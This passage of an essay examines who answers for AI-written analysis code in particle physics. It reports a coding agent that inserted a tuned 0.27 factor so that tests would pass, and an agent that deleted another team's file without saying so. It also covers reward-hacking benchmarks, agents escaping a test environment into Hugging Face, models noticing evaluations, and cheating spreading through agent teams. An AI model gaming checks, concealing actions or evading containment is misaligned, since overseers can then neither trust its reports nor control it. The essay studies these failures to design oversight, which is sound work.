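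That answer also limits her argument. She agrees with Eamon Duede, another philosopher, that opacity does no harm when an AI system only suggests a hypothesis and scientists justify it by other means. The same reasoning should extend to computer code. Nobody can follow everything that happens inside a coding agent, but a physicist can read, run and change the program it writes. If a physicist does so and finds the program correct, it no longer matters how the agent arrived at it.

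Her argument therefore applies most directly to an analysis that contains a neural network, such as one that separates photons from background. It applies to ordinary AI-written code only if nobody has read the code, which becomes more likely as the amount of code grows.

### Peters on responsibility without full transparency

Uwe Peters accepts that science needs trust between accountable people but denies premise 4. He and Koskinen exchanged several papers in 2024. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters argues that Koskinen's standard would also rule out trust in human scientists, because human minds are opaque too.

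Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can justify the diagnosis by pointing to plaques in a particular region, her training on thousands of scans and her record of accurate diagnoses, but she cannot prove that nothing else influenced her judgment. Peters argues that if her reasons are good enough, similar reasons should be good enough for an AI classifier, and that if they are not, nobody should trust her either.

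Developers can supply such reasons with tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a result. Koskinen had objected, in her answer to Peters's first paper, that these tools offer only rationalizations after the fact. Peters replies that developers can test the explanations by masking the features that a tool picks out to see whether the classifier gets worse, or by checking whether different tools pick out the same features. No single method is foolproof, but agreement among several is good evidence.

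He does not think that reliability alone is enough. For scientists to trust the developers of an opaque model, the developers must

- make sure that it is accurate,
- have experts validate it,
- design and update it together with scientists,
- monitor and constrain it in use, and
- provide explanations that are plausible and sufficiently faithful to what the model does.

The degree of faithfulness required may depend on what is at stake in the study. Peters also suggests that trust comes in degrees, so research that uses an opaque model might deserve somewhat less trust than research that doesn't.

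The comparison with human minds is a stronger objection to Koskinen's position than the appeal to explanation tools. Science has never required complete knowledge of how someone reached a conclusion. She can still say that scientists know the usual human errors and have had centuries to develop safeguards against them, whereas the toaster patch exploited a weakness that no one would have expected in a person. That is a reason to be cautious with unfamiliar systems, but it weakens as people study them, and it does not support the claim that nobody could ever take responsibility.

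Peters's reply works well for a network that ATLAS members train, test and monitor themselves. It works less well for a commercial coding agent, because the physicists who use the agent had no part in designing or training it. The person who signs for the result is then not one of the people who could meet Peters's conditions, and may never have spoken to them.

The two philosophers also mean different things by responsibility. In her answer of May 2024, which Peters quotes, Koskinen requires that somebody be able to describe, on request, the basis on which a system classified the data. She accepts that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building tools that they cannot answer for in this way. Peters agrees that developers can be blamed but finds her view too lenient, because they choose the training data and the tests and so have a duty to do that part properly.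 For Peters, responsibility depends on whether someone has examined the system with enough care.

### Ortmann on AlphaFold2

In a 2025 reply to Koskinen, Jakob Ortmann rejects premise 1 as it applies to AI. His example is AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists rely on it although nobody can say in detail how it arrives at a prediction. Ortmann argues that they need good empirical evidence that it is reliable for the purpose at hand, and trustworthy researchers who gathered that evidence properly. He doesn't think they need to trust AlphaFold2 itself, or anyone who understands its inner workings.

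Moral trust therefore does not disappear on his account. It moves from the people who built the system to the people who tested it, and testing an opaque system is something a human can understand completely. If a network gives the right answer in 300 out of 300 independent trials, its error rate is probably below 1%, because a network that was wrong 1% of the time would pass them all with a probability of only

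0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The calculation requires no knowledge of the network. It does require that the trials resemble the cases in which scientists will later use it.

Koskinen had already discussed a related view from Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, who hold that scientists can rely on opaque simulations that consistently give reliable results. She thought this described current practice well but ignored who is responsible. Ortmann's version largely resolves this objection, because the testers can answer for their tests. It also helps with Koskinen's worry about value judgments, such as how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer real events. Tests measure both error rates, and a human can then decide whether the balance is acceptable.

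I find no flaw in this for protein structures, where an experiment can show whether the prediction was right.

Results are often harder to check in physics. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, a case study of AI-written software in cosmology, Nguyen (2026) distinguishes physics from protein structure prediction, where the numbers themselves are the target. Physicists also need the numbers to come from the right theory, because a program with a wrong mechanism can agree with every test and fail elsewhere. When ATLAS measures the Higgs mass, there is also no known answer to compare with. Members can test a network on simulated events, but that test is only as reliable as the simulation.

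Ortmann's reply therefore succeeds where people can test a system on cases like those they will use it for. Where they cannot, Machery's thinner notion of reliance faces the same limit, because it also requires evidence that the work is competent. Someone still has to judge whether the tests were the right ones, and under the publishers' rules that person is the human who signs.

### One physicist and 20,000 lines of code

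Suppose a physicist asks an AI agent for a complete analysis, gets 20,000 lines of code and signs for the result. A colleague who wants to use it could want the physicist to answer for it in three separate ways: by explaining why the code does what it does, by having checked it, and by bearing the penalty if it is wrong. A person can do any one of these without the others.

Nguyen's project gives some idea of what explaining and checking involve. Over 12 working days in 2026, Nguyen supervised the coding agent Claude Code as it wrote about 2,100 lines of code that predict how galaxies cluster. The agent worked in 57 sessions and compared its results with those of an established program. Of the 15 problems Nguyen documented, the agent solved ten alone and two with a hint, and the other three required the physicist's judgment.

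One of the three took up most of the project. For 33 sessions the agent adjusted coefficients in a design that could not represent the physics, and some predictions stayed wrong by 8% to 86%. Nguyen asked it to reconsider the design, but it defended its choice and kept adjusting. Then Nguyen told it that a certain damping effect depends on the direction of observation. The agent rewrote the code in a single session, and the errors fell to 1% or 2%.

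To remove the remaining discrepancy, the agent multiplied one term by 0.27, which it found by trying values until all nine outputs were within 1% of the reference. Every test passed. The written instructions forbade fudge factors, but the agent treated the number as a free parameter. When Nguyen asked what the number corresponded to in the theory, the agent confirmed that it corresponded to nothing. The code would have given wrong predictions for a universe with different parameters. Three new lines without a tuned number replaced it within the hour.

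A signer who could not have asked that question would have signed for the wrong code, believing it was right. To explain the code, a physicist must know what each number is for but need not remember every line. The agent can help, as it did here by answering truthfully once asked.

If the effort grew in proportion to the length of the code, 20,000 lines would take

12 × 20,000 / 2,100 ≈ 114 working days

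of supervision, and about 29 problems would need a physicist's judgment. This is probably too pessimistic. Moreno and colleagues observe that most of the code in a typical analysis resembles code in dozens of others from the same collaboration, so much of it should be routine. Nguyen's is also a single case from April 2026, with one supervisor, and newer models may need less help. But even a tenth of those problems would be three places where a physicist who merely ran the tests would have missed something important.

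Records help a signer explain the work later. Nguyen kept a detailed log and recommends that AI-assisted software always come with one. But the log listed the fixes without recording whether the human or the agent had proposed them, so the attribution depends partly on Nguyen's memory, and the session transcripts had been deleted before anyone could audit them. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that papers state the exact model, its instructions and its settings, and name the human responsible for verifying each AI contribution. The name is the most useful of these to a colleague, who then knows whom to ask.

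Checking one analysis takes longer than explaining it, but it is feasible. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, reading 20,000 lines takes 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Moreno and colleagues say a typical analysis takes years, so the reading time is modest by comparison. The physicist should also vary the inputs and set each tuned number to an extreme value to see what breaks. Nguyen did this with the 0.27 and would like such tests to run automatically before an agent can commit its code.

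The physicist could sign without opening any of the files and would still be the person whom arXiv suspends or a collaboration disciplines.

### As the output grows

Now let the agent produce more, while the physicist has 400 hours a year for reading code.

| AI-written code signed for in a year | Hours needed to read it | Share that the physicist can read |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 lines (one analysis) | 100 | 100% |
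| 200,000 lines (10 analyses) | 1,000 | 40% |
| 2,000,000 lines (100 analyses) | 10,000 | 4% |

Checking breaks down first. The physicist can read only the parts that matter most, which is sensible, or have other AI agents review the code, but then someone has to answer for those agents too. Reviewing agents can catch many faults, but if they share a blind spot with the agent that wrote the code, they will miss the same ones.

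A physicist can explain somewhat more analyses than they can read in full, because they can understand the design of an analysis without reading all of it. One person could probably explain ten designs. With a hundred, the physicist would be repeating the agents' own summaries, and a colleague could learn as much by asking the agents directly.

The penalty survives any amount of growth, at least formally. But it gradually stops giving the physicist a reason to check, because a person can lose a career only once. Suppose that checking an analysis costs the physicist 1 unit of effort, that a career is worth 20, and that each unchecked analysis independently has a 10% chance of ending it. Checking all of n analyses costs n. Checking none has an expected cost of

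20 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

For one analysis, that is 2 against 1, so a self-interested physicist checks. For 16 it is 16.3 against 16, so checking is still just worthwhile. For 17 it is 16.7 against 17, so checking nothing is better. Checking half of them isn't worthwhile either. Each additional unchecked analysis adds less risk than the one before, so a physicist who leaves a few unchecked may as well leave them all.

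The numbers are invented, and a conscientious physicist would refuse to sign long before this point. But the cap on the penalty is real, and a harsher penalty only moves the threshold. A rule that makes a human responsible for everything an AI system produces therefore becomes a weaker safeguard as the amount to check grows.

When AI agents do the work, the person who signs for it is the only one responsible. Team leaders also answer for more work than they can read, and collaborations manage well enough with them. But the 20 or 30 people in an institute can explain their own work and have their own careers to lose, so the leader's responsibility is added to theirs.

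It may even be hard to decide who should sign. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes discoveries that emerge from many agents at several institutions, some proposing ideas and others testing or criticizing them, and considers human models of authorship inadequate for this. It suggests that a record of which agent contributed what could serve as a basis for sharing rewards, and that better measures of credit might also help enforce accountability. Such a record would let a collaboration trace a fault to a particular agent. To get an explanation from a human, the collaboration would also need the record to name a person for each step who had accepted responsibility for it before the fault appeared.

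The obvious remedy is to divide the work among several people. If four physicists each sign for a quarter of the 20,000 lines, each has 25 hours of reading to do, and a fifth physicist can answer for how the parts fit together. Ten times as much code would need ten times as many people. If a collaboration wants a signature to mean that somebody checked the code, it would have to limit how much one person may sign for and accept that its agents can produce results no faster than its members can check them.

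## Which mechanisms have a counterpart for AI contributors

If physicists may sign only for as much AI-written work as they can check, a collaboration will want other grounds for relying on its AI agents. Its grounds for relying on people include admission, service work, reputation and sanctions. Which of these can also work for agents depends partly on what agents do now.

Moreno and colleagues used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to make six measurements, each from a short prompt, with data from CMS and from ALEPH, a detector at CERN's previous large collider. Each analysis took about ten hours. The agents worked without human guidance until a human had to approve the analysis, before they looked at the full data in the region where the signal would appear. One of the measurements, a map of how jets radiate in electron-positron collisions, had not been published before. It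 is apparently the first new measurement in particle physics that an AI agent produced on its own.

Of the nine agent results that can be compared with published values, eight were within two standard deviations. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard deviations too low. Some of the agreement among the other eight means little. For the strength of one Higgs signal relative to theory, the agents got 1.20 ± 1.13, which would have agreed with almost any plausible value. In the Higgs analysis, a faulty test made every fit look almost perfect until the agent replaced the test. Moreno and colleagues found that the agents usually identified weaknesses correctly but didn't always fix them.

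*DrSai* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that turns a physicist's request into a complete analysis at BESIII, an experiment in Beijing. In a test on about 108 million simulated collisions, the system recovered ten known decay rates well. Its use in real analyses is in progress. The review *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports a success rate of over 90% for the system. However, He and colleagues defined success in their own evaluation as completing every step, and they warn that some failures along the way can bias the final number.

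Other agents repeat published work. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) reports that an agent reproduced four results from a study for a planned Chinese collider to within about 2%. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) set agents the harder task of reproducing LHC searches from public papers alone, and according to Moreno and colleagues, no agent reliably beat a physicist working with an agent. Agents also help to run machines such as the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in California that has a control system driven by a language model.

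### Admission by permission and by vouching

Open-source software projects have more experience than physics collaborations in handling AI contributions. Strangers propose changes, and a small group of maintainers reviews each one before it enters the official version. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for turning programs into machine code, received more and more low-quality AI-assisted contributions during 2025. It responded with the policy explained in *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*.

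Under the policy, LLVM contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review its output before they ask anyone else to. They must also be able to answer questions about the output and label changes that contain a lot of AI-generated material. The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. The project council approved one exception, after a formal proposal, for a bot that maintains certain build files. This exception resembles the way ATLAS admits a short-term associate for a single project.

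The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has similar rules. Its *AI Coding Assistants* document allows an AI assistant to find a bug, reproduce it and write a fix, but the assistant must never send anything itself. It also may not add the line that certifies a contributor's right to submit the code, because only a human can legally do that. A separate line records which AI tool and model version helped.

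Both projects therefore admit the human and treat the agent as that person's tool. They need such rules partly because the effort required to contribute used to screen contributions. LLVM maintainers often reviewed changes from strangers because sending one suggested that the person might stay and become useful.

When writing a change takes almost no effort, contributors can have reason to submit changes that will probably be rejected. Suppose an accepted change is worth 20 hours of work to a contributor, and the chance of acceptance is p. A contributor who weighs only that value against their own time submits the change if 20p is more than the hours it takes to write. If writing takes eight hours, p must be above 40%. If an agent does it in six minutes of the contributor's time, p need only be above 0.5%. Even if contributors are as competent as before, maintainers may then have to read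 200 submissions to find one good one.

Vouching is one replacement for the lost effort. Willison (2026) describes Vouch, programmer Mitchell Hashimoto's system, in which people can contribute to a project only after somebody trusted has vouched for them. Projects can also block a bad contributor by "denouncing" them. According to Vouch's own description, reproduced by ecosyste.ms, each project decides who may vouch and what the consequences are, so a person who vouches for a careless newcomer may lose nothing. By contrast, an institute that brings a careless student into LHCb still has to work with the same colleagues the next year. A project could get closer to this by suspending anyone whose newcomers keep causing trouble.

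Vouching provides some evidence about the person who runs the agent but very little about the agent. A collaboration can do more by controlling what the agent can access. BESIII already restricts DrSai to its own members because BESIII data are confidential. It could also give an agent read access to calibration data only, much as LHCb gives software associates access to its software but not to physics results.

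Such limits should include more than instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on hacking puzzles and found that telling them not to cheat reduced cheating but did not end it. They recommend technical controls, such as cutting off internet access. Such controls can also fail, as when a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). Still, a collaboration can confine an agent far more tightly than it could a doctoral student, and can do so before it knows whether the agent is any good.

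### Service work when effort is cheap

AI systems can take over a good deal of service work. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant that would help operators deal with faults in the detector that triggers ALICE's data taking. The experiment cannot record physics data without this detector. In *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics*, Aarrestad, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2026) want to automate calibration, data quality and operations, and to cut the staff effort for the first two tenfold.

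When a physicist spends six months on calibration, colleagues can infer that this person probably means to stay. They cannot infer this from six months of an agent's work, because the agent gives up nothing and its owner gives up very little. The subscription that Moreno and colleagues used costs about 200 dollars a month. If a collaboration credited agents' hours, institutes could also meet their quotas without sending anyone who knows the detector.

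An agent's work can still be good evidence of its competence, and probably better evidence than a person's service is. Examiners can have an agent calibrate a thousand simulated detectors, each with a fault they chose, which they couldn't ask of a student. In a small version of such an examination, He and colleagues had eight models attempt each of ten measurement tasks ten times. Some of the more advanced models failed at simple tasks because their reasoning became too complicated, so a physicist relying on the models' general reputation could have picked the wrong one. CMS's conditions for authorship specify months of work but not its quality, whereas an agent could qualify solely through a test of quality.

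An agent also leaves a complete record of what it did, so a supervisor need not rely on memory, but a long record can be hard to check. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, a task produced about 111 messages on average, and the AI judge that searched them for cheating tended to miss signs of it in transcripts of more than 100 messages. The team had to add a pattern-matching program and a human reviewer.

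Automation could meanwhile weaken the evidence about people. Take the earlier example based on ALICE's formula, in which 500 members shared 100 posts' worth of unpaid service and each owed 50 days a year. Suppose that calibration and data quality account for 55 of the posts and that automation cuts them to 5.5. The members' shares fall to

(100 − 49.5) / 500 = 0.101 of a post,

or about 25 days. Everyone will welcome the free time, but newcomers then have half as long to learn how the detector fails, and supervisors have half as long to see how they work. LLVM has the same concern. It forbids the use of AI on tasks labelled as good first issues, because it keeps them for beginners to learn on. A collaboration could reserve some calibration work for students in the same way, even where an agent would be faster.

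### Track records of model versions

The most visible attempt to keep track records of AI models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by passing the check on their work without doing the work properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

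Cheating rates for the 20 models range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. A physicist choosing an agent should certainly consider a difference between 1% and 60%, but small differences are less informative. Twenty-five scenarios with five repeats make 125 runs, or more if some scenarios have several variants. In 125 runs, 0.8% is one run with cheating, and a model with a true rate of 3% would cheat in at most one run about 11% of the time.

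Low rates also add up. If an analysis offered 100 independent opportunities to cheat, an agent that took each with a probability of 0.8% would cheat at least once in

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

of analyses. Most steps in an analysis are probably less tempting than the test scenarios, so this is a pessimistic figure. On the other hand, tests of this kind can miss cheating. The UK AI Security Institute, AISI, which used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, treats its results as lower bounds for that reason.

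A record like this applies to only one version of a model. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan lists six days before Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Neon. A developer's reputation is therefore a poor guide to its next model. Moreno and colleagues repeated their Higgs analysis with two other models, using the same instructions and data. One of them, Claude Fable 5, got a negative signal strength, while Opus 4.8 had got 1.20. The uncertainties were large and each model ran only once, so the difference isn't evidence that either was wrong. But if Opus 4.8 were replaced by Fable 5, colleagues who had come to rely on it would be relying on a different analyst.

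If the supplier updates a model during an analysis, the collaboration has a new contributor with the same name. The collaboration can ask for a fixed version, and it should record the version used for every piece of work, as the Linux kernel project does. It has to test the model again after each update, whereas a human expert's record stays relevant for decades.

Copies of a model also share its faults, and this matters a great deal when many uncertainties have to be combined. Take again the 67 components of the ATLAS photon energy uncertainty, which come to 83 MeV if they are independent, and treat them as equal. If one model had estimated all of them, its errors might lean the same way. With N components and a correlation ρ between any two errors, the total grows by a factor of

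√(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For N = 67 components with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.1, the uncertainty grows by a factor of √7.6, or about 2.8, from 83 MeV to 229 MeV. This exceeds the total published uncertainty on the Higgs mass, even though nobody would notice a correlation that small between any two components.

Moreno and colleagues used the same model for the agents that did the analysis and for those that reviewed it. They withheld the method's instructions from one reviewer so that it would judge the work as an outsider, but that reviewer still had the same training as the analysts. A collaboration that uses different developers' models for analysis and review should get more independent reviews, though models trained on similar text may still share blind spots. One advantage of shared faults is that once somebody finds a fault in one copy of a model, everyone knows to look for it in the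 others.

The hardest problem for track records is that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A good score may therefore describe only how the model behaves when tested. The finding doesn't establish that the model behaves worse elsewhere, but more tests of the same kind would not settle the question.

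AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. Physicists have another method: hiding a test in ordinary work. In September 2010, a small group secretly added a false signal to the data of the LIGO and Virgo detectors, and members prepared a paper about it before learning in March 2011 that it was false. A collaboration could similarly test its AI agents by hiding known faults in the data it gives them. The faults would have to be realistic enough that the agents could not tell which data were the test.

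An agent's record from working alone may also be a poor guide to how it behaves among other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so when the cheat was labelled "accepted". The habit carried over to new problems. When the record of teammates' work was empty, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. A collaboration that runs agents in teams should therefore test them as a team.

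### Withdrawing access, retraining and deterrence

A collaboration that catches an agent fabricating a cross-check can cut off its access within minutes, without a hearing or a two-thirds majority. This prevents further damage there, though copies of the agent may keep running elsewhere. The developer can also retrain the model to cheat less, and neither measure depends on the agent caring what happens to it.

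Deterrence works only if the prospect of a later loss affects how a contributor acts. A self-interested person does a tedious check if q × L > g, where q is the chance of being exposed for skipping it, L the resulting loss and g the gain from skipping it. In Moreno and colleagues' framework, every subordinate agent starts without memories and ends with its task. If nothing that happens after the task affects how the agent acts, L is zero and raising q cannot deter it. Detection is still worthwhile because it lets people discard work done without the check.

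Retraining changes a system's tendencies, whereas deterrence changes only the consequences it expects. Retraining can penalise only detected cheating, so a model may learn either to work honestly or to cheat without being detected. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to worse behaviour of other kinds.

It is not known whether any AI system responds to a threatened loss. Kouremetis and colleagues came close to testing this. They had each model attempt the same 23 puzzles with no instruction about cheating, with a plain rule against it, and with a severe warning. In the warning, they listed the forbidden acts and told the model that someone was monitoring the evaluation and that cheating meant automatic failure. The table shows the percentage of puzzles on which each model tried to cheat.

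| Model | No instruction | Plain rule | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 33.0 | 18.6 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4 | 69.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 52.2 | no valid run | 43.5 |

Opus 4.8 largely stopped cheating once there was a rule, even without a threat. Much of the cheating counted in the first column was searching the web for solutions, which no instruction had forbidden. Gemini 3 Flash looks more like a case of deterrence, since it broke the plain rule but complied with the warning. But the warning also described the forbidden acts in more detail, which alone may explain the difference. Some of the variation is also chance, because there was only one attempt per puzzle.

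A better experiment would keep the list of forbidden acts fixed and vary only the stated chance of detection and the size of the penalty. A system that responds to threats should cheat less as the expected penalty (q × L) rises, while one that only follows instructions should behave much the same at a 1% chance of detection as at 99%. If cheating did fall, it would still be unclear whether the model cares about the penalty or has learned from human writing how people act under threat. A collaboration could accept that uncertainty if the effect also held in ordinary work.

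Sanctions on people also warn everyone else. Vaid's results suggest that such warnings may fail badly with agents. Most of them copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated, about the same share as agents that started with an empty record. Whoever runs a team of agents should probably delete a cheat from the shared record instead of leaving it as a warning.

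The developer, unlike the agent, has something to lose, but a single collaboration has little effect on a company with billions in revenue. If it cancelled 500 subscriptions at 200 dollars a month, the developer would lose 1.2 million dollars a year. Public results such as Gray Swan's probably put more pressure on developers, because every customer can see them.

### Who pays for the damage

The law makes people and companies pay for harm that AI systems cause. In the European Union, the 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and expressly includes AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. Where the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to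 prove, a court can presume it. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that its later update introduces. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Liability under the directive gives developers a reason to be careful, but it would seldom help a physics collaboration. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. If an agent flooded a detector hall, the collaboration would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or prove negligence. It is hard to see who could sue if the agent instead introduced an error of 0.1 GeV into the measured Higgs mass.

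California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. OpenAI had developed the agents and was also running them when they escaped. Responsibility would be harder to divide if a university had deployed the agents and a student had written their instructions, because the developer, the university and the student could each argue that one of the others should have prevented the harm.

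Compulsory insurance, which the European Parliament suggested for robots in a 2017 resolution, would at least make sure that somebody pays. Insurers that charged more for error-prone systems would also reward developers for making better ones. But copies of a model fail together, which again causes difficulty. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a claim for a million dollars. It expects to pay 10 million dollars a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is only about 3 million, so the insurer can set a premium with some confidence. If all the customers use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of having to pay a billion dollars, and otherwise pays nothing.

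The same resolution asked the Commission to consider creating a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that the robots themselves could be liable. But an AI system can pay damages only from money someone has given it. A developer could put a small sum in the system's name and leave victims to sue the system, and would then have less reason to be careful than it has now.

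In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts so that they have something to lose by harming people. This would supply the L missing from the inequality. It would work only if a system's behaviour depends on what it stands to lose, which nobody has established yet.

### Checking the work instead of the worker

A mathematician who receives a proof from an AI system may not need any of these arrangements. If the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result does not depend on the author's care, honesty or track record.

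A machine-checked proof still requires some trust. The checking program has to be correct, though its core is small and many people have examined it. Someone also has to read the statement and check that it means what it should. In Lean, for example, dividing a number by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers. A careless statement can therefore be true in Lean but differ from the theorem its author had in mind. A reader should also look for extra assumptions, which Lean can list. These checks take far less work than following a proof of ten thousand lines, and people who have never met whoever wrote the proof can do them.

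Software can sometimes meet the same standard. LLVM's policy cites as a good example a contribution that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimization preserves a program's meaning. The maintainers call such a proof a strong signal of correctness, but they still have to decide whether they want the change.

Physicists could also use proofs of this kind to show that a selection program applies the criteria in the paper, or that a new version of some code gives the same output as the old one. Nguyen's agent would have had trouble proving that its factor of 0.27 followed from the theory.

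Calibration and data selection have no such check, because whether they are right depends on the state of a physical detector. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes the problem for data quality. An LHC experiment has around a hundred million readout channels. An unnoticed fault can invalidate entire analyses, but flagging data too cautiously throws good data away. AI systems can learn to spot faults from expert-labelled examples, but rare or new kinds of fault have few or no examples, and the detector changes as it ages.

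Simulated faults provide some of the missing examples, and physicists can test an agent on them as often as they like, but only on faults that somebody thought to simulate. Known particles provide another partial check, because the Z peak may appear at the wrong mass if an agent calibrates the photon energies badly. However, the peak cannot independently test the energy scale if physicists used it to set that scale, as at ATLAS.

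Moreno and colleagues' agents worked without some of the original experiments' calibrations, which were missing from the public data. A proof could have established that their programs applied a given correction exactly as written. But a person or machine still has to measure how far a calorimeter sags under its own weight, and everyone who uses the number relies on that person or machine.
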